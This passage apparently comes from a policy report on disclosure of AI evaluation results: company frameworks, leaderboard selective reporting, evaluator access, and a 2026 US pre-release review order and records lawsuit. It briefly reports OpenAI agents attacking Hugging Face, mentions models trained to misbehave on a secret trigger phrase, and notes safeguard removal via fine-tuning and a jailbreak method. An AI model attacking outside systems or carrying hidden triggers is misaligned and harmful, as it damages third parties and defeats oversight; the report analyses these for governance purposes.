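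Most frameworks also let the company decide later what to do. They use phrases like "may consider" for steps as important as pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto, so readers often can't tell whether the board, the chief executive or the safety staff has real authority over a release. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors' models, so all of them could lower their standards together.

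Some companies weakened their commitments without clear justification when they revised their frameworks. A company can have a good reason to drop a commitment, for example if a test turns out to be useless. But if it doesn't publish a list of changes with its reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether it had a good one.

Stelling and colleagues graded only documents, so a company gets no credit for a risk officer it doesn't mention and loses no points for ignoring its own promises. They also checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The low percentages depend partly on the choice of standard, which Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, had proposed earlier with others. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores are probably more reliable for comparing companies than for concluding that 18% is a failing grade.

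California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law could make frameworks vaguer, because a company that promises little has less to violate.

### Results with and without safeguards

For *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the safety organisation FAR.AI reviewed the evaluation results that six leading developers had published for their recent models, most of them from 2024. They did not rate the disclosures on a numerical scale.

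| Developer and model | Results before safeguards | Results after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | yes, with figures | yes, with figures |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | whether a "low-refusal" version crossed thresholds | none |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | none | yes, but without refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | unclear | unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | none | a brief test of refusals |
| DeepSeek, V3 | none | none |

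Meta's entry is unclear because its public account of its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests was a single sentence. Meta reported no meaningful increase in what malicious users could do, but didn't say which version of the model it had tested. In separate cyber tests, Meta described models as running "without guardrails", yet they still refused some requests. A model that refuses a task may seem unable to do it, so the cyber tests could have underestimated the models' abilities.

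Google published results for Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place. The omission of results for the unprotected model matters because Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5, which means training it further on their own data, and did not restrict what the data contained. According to Bowen and colleagues, this made it trivial to remove the safeguards. A determined customer could therefore turn the model into something closer to the unprotected one.

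A reader who knows both how dangerous a model is and how reliably it refuses harmful requests can judge its release better than with either result alone. If a model is dangerous but reliably refuses, its developer might reasonably offer it through its own servers, but shouldn't let people download it. A harmless model that rarely refuses may be safe to release, but its developer should fix the safeguards before the next model.

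Bowen and colleagues found that outside evaluators mostly tested models with the safeguards on, possibly because developers gave them no other versions. The pre-mitigation results that companies did publish therefore had little independent confirmation.

The review is a short position piece, and its examples are now old. Its main recommendation is that the law should require developers to give both sets of results to approved government bodies and a less detailed minimum to the public. This would help officials judge a developer's claims, but it would help everyone else less, because they would still depend on those officials to tell them if something was wrong.

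### A score for openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is a larger audit that covers both kinds of result and many other topics. It asked 100 questions about each of 13 companies and gave one point for every adequate disclosure. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

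The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to earn a high one.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not comparable. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and the researchers made several others stricter. All 14 companies in the 2024 edition submitted their own reports, which could include previously unpublished information, but only seven of 13 did so in 2025. The researchers had to collect public information about the other six themselves, including Mistral, whose score fell by 37 points, more than any other company's. Some companies did stop publishing information they had published before, but the data are not enough to determine how much of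 the fall this explains.

Only 14 of the questions concern evaluations of capabilities, risks and safeguards. The rest cover topics such as training data, water use and terms of service, so the separate counts are more useful here than the total.

| What the company disclosed about its main model | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Capability evaluations, at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating them | 2 |
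| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
| Risk evaluations, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating them | 1 |
| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Thresholds for unacceptable risk | 7 |

In this index, capability evaluations are mostly tests of useful skills. Nearly every company publishes them because, as Wan and colleagues point out, good scores help sell the model. Evidence of risk, on the other hand, might help someone sue. Nine companies published no risk results at release, which suggests that few customers assume the worst when a score is missing, although the argument about apples implies they should.

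IBM's high score also shows that people can know almost everything about one model and still have no say over the models that worry them most. IBM puts the total cost of one of its Granite 3 models at about $10 million, which is very little for this industry. The models that seem to have used the most computing power come from the companies that disclose the least about how much they used.

None of these audits measured who gains control when a developer discloses more. To measure this, researchers would have to trace a published result to a decision, such as a delayed release or a cancelled contract, and show that the decision would have been different without the result. A company could double its transparency score while the same few executives made every decision. It could lose far more control by showing one bad result to a regulator who can block the release, even if it published nothing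 new.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Developers can also have unequal access to a test that looks the same for everyone. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score and rank the models. It measures people's preferences rather than danger, but its rules about who may test in private and who sees the results resemble those for safety tests.

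*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels and published a score only for the one they chose to release. Between January and March 2025, Google had 10 such versions on the main leaderboard, and Meta had 27 shortly before it released Llama 4. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

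Publishing only the best of many scores is misleading even if all the versions are the same. Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,200, and luck in the voting typically moves each measured score by about 10 points. The best copy will score about 1,220 on average. If the developer publishes only that score, the model looks about 20 points better than it is, even though every vote is genuine. Milgrom's buyer had the same problem when he saw the three best results without knowing that there were ten.

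Singh and colleagues tried this on the site itself. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which makes these models and competes on the leaderboard.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap between them could easily be luck. This is true, but a developer exploits that luck when it keeps the higher score. LMArena's better argument is that votes keep arriving after release, so a lucky score drifts back towards the true one. It calculated that testing 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage then fades to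 nothing.

The organisers are probably right that the paper overstates the size of the effect, though the direction of the bias is much more certain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place, but about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The simulation also depends on how much the versions differ, which they had to assume.

LMArena also argued that private testing helps developers find their best model, that any provider may do it, and that large companies test more versions because they build more. It had published a policy on unreleased models in March 2024. But it promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several versions, which suggests that the rule had not been obvious, and laboratories unaware of the rule would have gained little from it. Singh and colleagues learned of the practice only after they asked the organisers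 about something else in November 2024.

The programmer Simon Willison complained that the site's first reply, on social media, avoided the main issue. He thought the rejected versions' hidden scores were useful information about how well a company was doing. If 26 of Meta's 27 versions did worse than the one it chose, the public would learn something from those 26 scores too.

Each contest also gives the developer a question from a real user, which it can use to improve its next model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly available weights shared 29.7%. LMArena objected that open models had taken part in 40.9% of contests. The researchers had counted another 41 fully open-source models separately, with 8.9%, and adding these brings their total for open models to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

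The benefit of training on Chatbot Arena data is less clear. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of this data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. But they measured this on a fixed set of 500 questions, with another AI model as the judge, and LMArena replied that the result does not carry over to a site where people vote.

LMArena has since changed some of its rules. Under a September 2025 policy, it marks a score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive if it collected the original votes before the model's release. By April 2026 the site, now called Arena, required a developer that wanted an early score to confirm in writing that it would release the model it had tested. These rules make it harder to publish a score for one model and sell another. However, the 2025 policy still gives the results for unreleased versions only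 to their developer. Singh and colleagues had wanted the site to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time.

### Paying for the exam

A developer can gain special access by funding a test. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and kept most of it private so that models couldn't learn the answers. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, up from about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the work and could see most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this.

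Epoch said that its contract had stopped it from revealing OpenAI's role earlier, and admitted that it should have insisted on being more open with its contributors. It added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was preparing a separate set whose solutions OpenAI would not see. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10%. OpenAI's earlier figure came from a different version of the model, which had used more computing power, so the later result doesn't prove that OpenAI had misused the answers.

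Keeping the funding secret was harmful mainly because it left readers unable to judge the first score. A mathematician who knew about the funding in December could have asked for a test on unseen problems before believing the result. Readers have the same reason to question a safety evaluation that a developer pays for, but only five of the 13 companies in the transparency index named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks.

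### What independent evaluators receive

Signatories to the European code of practice must give independent evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the one before it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Ask it questions, including a version that has not learned to refuse; read its reasoning; turn filters off | Train it further on the evaluator's own data; see how likely it considers each possible next word | See and change its internal workings |
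| The developer's own results | Statements about what its tests found | A detailed description of its methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Standard in the code, as the researchers read it | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

At Level 1, an evaluator of the hypothetical network test could run the model for ten hours herself, but the developer might tell her only that its own test found nothing above the threshold. At Level 2 she would read about the two-hour limit, and at Level 3 she could find the crashed servers in the logs.

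One kind of access can't substitute for another. If a developer has trained a model to behave badly only when it sees a secret phrase, an evaluator could question the model for months without finding the phrase. She would have a better chance if she could look inside the model. Evaluators also need enough time, since a huge archive of transcripts is of little use to someone who has a week to read it.

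Time has often been the tightest limit on outside evaluations. Evaluators had only about a week with two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed, so they find mainly obvious problems. As of January 2026, the researchers knew of no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 working days. A longer test can delay a release, and the developer may keep changing the model during it, so that evaluators end up testing a different version from the one customers get.

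Evaluators can also receive very little information. In one case, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This statement had some value because OpenAI would clearly have been lying if it were false, but METR couldn't use it to find a mistake in OpenAI's tests.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can clearly provide Level 2 access. One risk is that an evaluator might work out a model's size from the probabilities it gives to different words. Developers can reduce such risks by keeping the model on their own servers and giving the evaluator a restricted connection. Outside evaluators had apparently not yet tried Level 3 on any model with private weights. The researchers relied on public information, so they may have missed access that some companies already give.

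The three levels determine what an evaluator can see and check, but not what she may disclose. A developer could give her everything in Level 3 and still use a confidentiality agreement to keep her findings from the public. Even where she is free to speak, she may hesitate because the developer decides whether to invite her back.

### Evaluators inside the company

METR spent 11 weeks (about 55 working days) at Anthropic, so it avoided the problem of short deadlines. That was more than twice the minimum in the European code, although METR wasn't testing one particular model before its release. Readers still couldn't see the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

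In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in an essay that his company would accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same.

The six METR employees with staff-like access at Anthropic may notice things no system card would contain, including tests the company decided not to run. But they could become the only outsiders who know about these things, which would add six people to a small group of insiders. Whether their access makes control less concentrated depends largely on what they may publish without the company's consent, and a promise from a chief executive doesn't settle that.

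### How the public learned of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed reports on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended.

The first warning therefore came from the victim, Hugging Face, which had the skill to notice the attack and chose to announce it. If the agents had attacked a company that didn't notice, or preferred to keep quiet, the public would have waited at least until OpenAI investigated its own agents. A legal deadline might not have helped, because California's 15-day deadline for critical safety incidents requires developers to report to the state, not the public.

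## The 2026 United States review of frontier models

A national government can demand more from an AI developer than an outside evaluator can, and can do more with what it learns. In June 2026 the Trump administration began setting up a review in which federal agencies test the most capable American models before release. It has not published the review's rules or any results. Several of the main facts come from unnamed sources in news reports, and a lawsuit over the rules is still pending.

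### The Commerce Department's testing centre

Until then, the main federal tester was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration had founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, access to major new models before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, says these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

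In May 2026 the centre announced that it would also work with Google, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers to five. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reports that the announcement disappeared from the department's website within days. Unnamed people told The Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered its removal while they finished an executive order, in an article that Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

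The centre published some of its findings, although its agreements did not require it to. In late 2024 it and the UK's institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published reports on the results. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A bank considering running DeepSeek's model on its own servers could use that result without having to trust DeepSeek, but it should also have taken into account that the centre is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology.

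The centre published its reports by custom, and no one outside the government had a right to future ones, so officials could stop publication with an instruction.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June after a long argument about how early the government should get access to models. According to leaked accounts of an earlier draft, agencies would have had access 90 days before release, while some companies wanted 14 days, ITPro reports. A group of Republican politicians wanted to require government approval for "potentially dangerous" systems. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Trump cancelled a first signing because he did not want to slow innovation.

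The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to carry out section 3, which has these parts:

- 3(a), the benchmark. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security must develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes this determination after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
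- 3(b)(i), the request. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
- 3(b)(ii), the access period. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply.
- 3(b)(iii), the partners. The developer and the government work together to select the trusted partners that get early access. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.
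- 3(c), the limit. Nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though news accounts often describe them as the period before public release. The order sets no length for the partners' head start. If the government took all 30 days and the partners then had the model for another 30, everyone else would wait 60 days.

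Classifying the benchmark keeps developers from training their models to the test, and it keeps hostile governments from learning which attacks worry American officials most. But if the threshold is secret too, outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats two companies' models alike. The agency also has mixed interests, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum that told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The NSA may therefore want to use the same models it assesses for danger.

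Section 3 gives NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consulting role and doesn't require anyone to publish a result. As CBS News points out, neither the administration nor a developer even has to say that a review took place. That disclosure would be the least detailed of the five levels. If a developer says nothing about federal testing, outsiders can't tell whether it refused the review, passed it or has a model that is not covered.

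The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a security firm that the government leaves off the list of partners can't use the order to demand a reason. The Congressional Research Service says a voluntary review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are narrow, or if the access period is too short to find the risks.

### The halt to public reports

About a week after the signing, unnamed people told The Wall Street Journal that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, had asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. In the remarks the newspaper printed, a White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the request. She said that numerous agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

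Later reporting supports the claim that the centre stopped publishing its research. The Associated Press reported the halt in November and wrote that Congress had begun asking why in August (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, carried by ABC News, 2026). The reason for the halt is less certain. If officials only wanted silence while they worked on the order, the centre could have resumed publishing in August, when the 60 days ended.

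Some officials told the Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model testing, and that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Agencies have competed over threat assessments before, as the Air Force, Army and Navy did during the missile gap. But Cairncross also had a security case, because models such as Anthropic's Mythos could carry out cyberattacks, which made test results more sensitive than when CAISI began publishing. In February, before the order, he promised a policy in which security "is not viewed as a friction point for innovation", according to Mondaq's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*.

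OpenAI sided with CAISI and called for it to get more resources and responsibilities. Its executive Chris Lehane said the unit was capable of sophisticated testing. OpenAI may have believed this, and may also have preferred a civilian tester it knew to security agencies that might delay its products. David Sacks, an investor who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment whoever ran the tests.

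### Partner selection in June and July

On 12 June the Commerce Department used a different power, export control, against Anthropic. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the lawsuit over the review, alleges that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply with a directive. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the plaintiff is not the only source for that requirement.

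The government then let some organisations, which it called trusted partners, use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the controls on 30 June. It did not publish the partners' names or the criteria for choosing them. In late June OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to offer its new models only to partners the government had vetted.

These events make the word "voluntary" harder to interpret. Clause 3(c) limits what officials can do under section 3, but it doesn't restrict the export-control powers they used against Anthropic. A developer deciding whether to join the review would know that the government had shut down a competitor's models in an afternoon.

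Before June, the companies themselves chose the early users of their most powerful models. Anthropic gave Mythos to a handful of partners through Project Glasswing so they could strengthen their defences before others could use the model to attack them. OpenAI had a similar programme, Daybreak. In July, two unnamed people told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which organisations got access. A repost of the article, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), includes a White House official's reply that the government does not approve private companies' releases. Both statements could be true, since choosing who gets a model early is different from approving its release.

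The companies' own choices weren't neutral either, since they often included major business customers. A hospital that bought little from Anthropic or OpenAI might have had to wait for protection. A government could in principle put hospitals and water utilities first, but without the list, outsiders can't tell whether it did.

The administration also set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, as section 2(d) of the order required. It announced the clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July and said it had already begun collecting flaws and ranking them by urgency. The Treasury leads it with the cyber and security agencies. It is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and get patches to the people who need them.

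GOLD EAGLE could help firms repair their software without widening access to evaluation results. But the White House has not said which companies take part or on what terms. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for it, and warned that a central store of sensitive model details and cyber-threat data could attract attackers. Information sharing also seems to depend on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability. That protection was due to lapse on 30 September unless Congress extended it, and an administration official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it.

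### The framework

In early August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary framework but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House briefed a few companies on 4 August. *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, an AFP report in The Standard, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Officials said at the meeting that they would not publish the document, according to unnamed people cited in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

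Outsiders know about the framework's contents mainly from Axios, which relied on unnamed people briefed on White House meetings. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) summarises the reporting. The framework covers closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, if they have advanced capabilities that could threaten national security. It apparently doesn't define "closed" or "advanced" clearly. During a 30-day period, officials from several parts of the administration test the model in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's own employees face restrictions on using it.

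If the reports are right, the log could help find a leaker, much as Microsoft could use a private record of who opened which file. The limits on employees might prevent theft, but they could also stop the people who know the model best from noticing a mistake in the government's test.

The exemption for open models leaves a large gap. It covers the models of two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and an attacker can use a downloaded model without anyone's permission. The government may have had little choice, since it can't hold back a foreign model that is already on the internet. It may also have wanted to help American companies compete. Trump said he did not want restrictions that would let China get ahead. But the exemption makes the halt to CAISI's reports more harmful, because the centre had published test results on these models.

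Semafor reports industry concern that companies that did not attend the briefing may not volunteer for the review because they know too little about it. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules, and notes that developers of open models were mostly absent from the preview. Meta and Nvidia, which both build open models, did attend, so a company's size may have mattered more than the kind of model it makes.

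People who usually disagree about regulation have objected to the arrangement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime". The Center for Democracy and Technology asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wants Congress to pass a law creating a predictable process.

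OpenAI has been more positive. Sam Altman said in early September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and that the process was "productive". But OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that it often makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. With a published framework, OpenAI could partly determine this, at least for the developers that said they had joined.

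### The records suit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit organisation that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The law lets anyone request federal records, but the government may withhold some kinds. The organisation asked for the text of the framework and of GOLD EAGLE's terms, the names of participants, and the legal authority for both programmes. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or any model's results.

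It sued on 1 September and asked the court to order the records released by the end of the month. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) writes that the organisation sued because the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers can use them, with no oversight from Congress. Allen also says the administration has used its regulatory power to pit companies against one another and has retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology.

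In its court papers, Protect Democracy argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that a company left out of the programme can't find out why. It also points to people who had to make decisions without having read the federal framework, including California legislators who were about to vote on AI standards. Protect Democracy is the plaintiff, and its complaint makes some claims "on information and belief", meaning that it believes they are true but has no direct knowledge. Its account of the framework's contents comes from the same unnamed sources as the news reports.

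The White House has answered publicly that parts of the evaluation have to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. In August an unnamed official had gone further, saying that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

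The two sides reached an agreement in September, but on 30 October the National Cyber Director's office refused to produce the key documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the most detailed account. Bot Mutiny is a little-known website, but it describes a letter and an index that Protect Democracy has posted. In such an index, the government must describe each record it withholds and give a legal reason.

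| Withheld records | Date | Pages | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | national security; the 2015 information-sharing law; internal deliberation and legal advice |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | national security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

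The index of secret messages shows that the government cleared named partners for early access, which supports what CNBC's unnamed sources said in July. The government sent the first of these messages five weeks before the date on the framework, so it was clearing partners before it had finished the rules. According to the index, the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. This suggests that the developers proposed their customers and the government approved them, but it doesn't show whether officials removed or added any names.

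Some reasons for withholding are stronger than others. A list of organisations that hold an unreleased model could help thieves find the one with the weakest security, and a developer has a normal commercial interest in keeping its customers private. Neither reason applies to the criteria for choosing partners. The national security exemption claimed for the framework itself covers only classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The government may have classified the document later, or the official may have spoken carelessly.

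When Protect Democracy asked for the legal authority behind the two programmes, the government pointed only to the draft executive order. A statute may still support them, but if a clear one did, the government could have cited it without risking security. The index lists no terms for GOLD EAGLE.

A judge can read the withheld records in private and decide whether the reasons for withholding them are valid, even if the public never sees them. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November.

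### The centre's new line to the White House

By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that politicians could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring it more attention and money, both of which it needs. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and the head of NIST is also its acting director. In April one director lost the job within days of starting. The Wall Street Journal described him as a former Anthropic researcher, and some officials thought the administration's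 feud with Anthropic was the reason he lost it. His successor resigned after a few months.

An informal reporting line is harder to contest than a formal one. If Congress moved the centre into the White House by law, members could debate the change and attach conditions, such as a duty to publish. An informal request leaves the centre nominally independent, but real authority over its work may move to people not named on its reports.

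Two further steps in the autumn added little outside checking. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", and the Associated Press found in November that his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. If the auditors may report only to the companies that hire them, the accord will let more people check results but not discuss them publicly. Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy. Curi (2026) writes in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the force has to reconcile fiercely divided factions in the Cabinet, so the arrangements may change again.

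### What the British institute publishes

The UK's AI Security Institute also often gets early access to models, but it has kept publishing reports. It published one on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the same month Altman said his company had submitted that model to the American review. The American government has released nothing from its review of Astra, so the public knows little about that review beyond Altman's description of it as "productive".

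The order could delay British testing of American models. A developer that follows section 3 gives a covered model to the US government before any other trusted partner. If the British institute counts as a trusted partner, it could wait up to 30 days for the model, and a developer in a hurry might then leave it little time for testing before release. Protect Democracy notes that the White House won't disclose whether any foreign government is a trusted partner.

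The comparison is some evidence, though not strong, that a government can publish results without giving up security testing. Outsiders can't tell whether a British report has ever helped an attacker. The British institute can't order an American company to fix or withhold a model. It depends on developers for early access, which might make it cautious about what it publishes, though this is a guess. The American agencies have much more power to act, but so far they have chosen not to publish their results.

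### Who gained and who lost control

| | See the federal results | Check them | Speak about them | Act on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and White House officials | yes | yes, by running the model | yes, but have not done so | decide which models are covered; clear partners |
| The Commerce centre | its own | yes | stopped in June | no |
| Developers in the review | "as appropriate" | partly, with their own tests | unknown | decide on release, unless an export order stops them |
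| Trusted partners | unknown | partly, by running the model | unknown | repair their own systems |
| Congress | apparently not | no | yes, but has little to discuss | can pass a law or cut funds |
| The public and other firms | no | no | yes, but have little to discuss | can sue for records or buy elsewhere |

Security officials gained the most power. They now have early access to models, sole control of a benchmark and a say in who else gets access. The Commerce centre can no longer speak publicly. Developers lost some of their freedom to choose early users, although those at the August briefing know rules that their smaller competitors don't.

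It is less clear whether control as a whole became more concentrated. Before June, a few executives could decide alone who got Mythos or OpenAI's cyber model. Now a few executives and a few officials have to agree, which probably makes it harder for a developer to give a dangerous model to a careless customer. But outsiders are now less able to check and contest decisions about these models, because CAISI's reports ended and neither Congress nor the public got anything in their place. Control over early access to the most capable models therefore seems to have moved from companies towards the executive branch and become harder for anyone else to challenge.

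Congress could reverse much of this, but its members disagree on what they want. Some Republicans asked for mandatory approval of dangerous models, while Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, accused Trump of failing to protect people from AI at all. The Congressional Research Service suggests that members consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing before release.

Outsiders can't tell from this case whether the secret review makes models safer. The agencies may have found a serious weakness in Astra and had OpenAI repair it before release. Secrecy would hide that, as well as a careless test or a favour to a friendly company. It is also hard to separate the effects of secrecy from those of this administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Another government might have run the same review with less suspicion on both sides, or published its criteria and still favoured its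 allies.

Releasing the records could reduce some of these doubts. The 28 messages list the partners the government cleared, and the developers' customer lists presumably include the partners they proposed. Anyone who compared them would know whether officials had turned organisations away, and could then ask those organisations what reason they were given.

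## Disclosure designs applied to one test result

Executive Order 14409 is one of many disclosure designs. An industry body, researchers and think tanks have proposed others. The easiest way to compare the main ones is to apply each to the same bad test result.

### Reporting tiers for biological tests

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out what the Forum's member companies think a report on a biological test should reveal, and to whom.

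| Tier | Readers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the public | research question, general methods, models tested, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors | full accounts of how an attack might work, detailed methods, techniques for drawing out more ability |
| 3 | those who must guard against the danger, mainly the developer and sometimes the government | specific weaknesses of a model, training data, private test questions |

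The tier can depend on the result. Some experts want developers to publish more when claiming that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need evidence to check the claim and that evidence is less likely to help an attacker. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the harmful details private and publish little beyond an overall risk level.

This makes sense for recipes and attack steps. But the public would learn least about the models it has most reason to worry about. A developer reporting on its own model would also choose the tier while that model's release was in question, and the guidelines provide no way to appeal the choice.

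They do suggest that developers could disclose a specific weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

### Two proposals from 2024

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues proposed a government clearinghouse for reports of dangerous capabilities that could also help defenders. They interviewed 66 experts and settled on three roles. Finders, such as developers and evaluators, report a capability, a coordinator sorts the reports, and defenders, such as the agency responsible for that danger, respond.

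In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, who informs the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA verifies the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer guards the model more closely. Agencies then use the model to find flaws so they can be fixed. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

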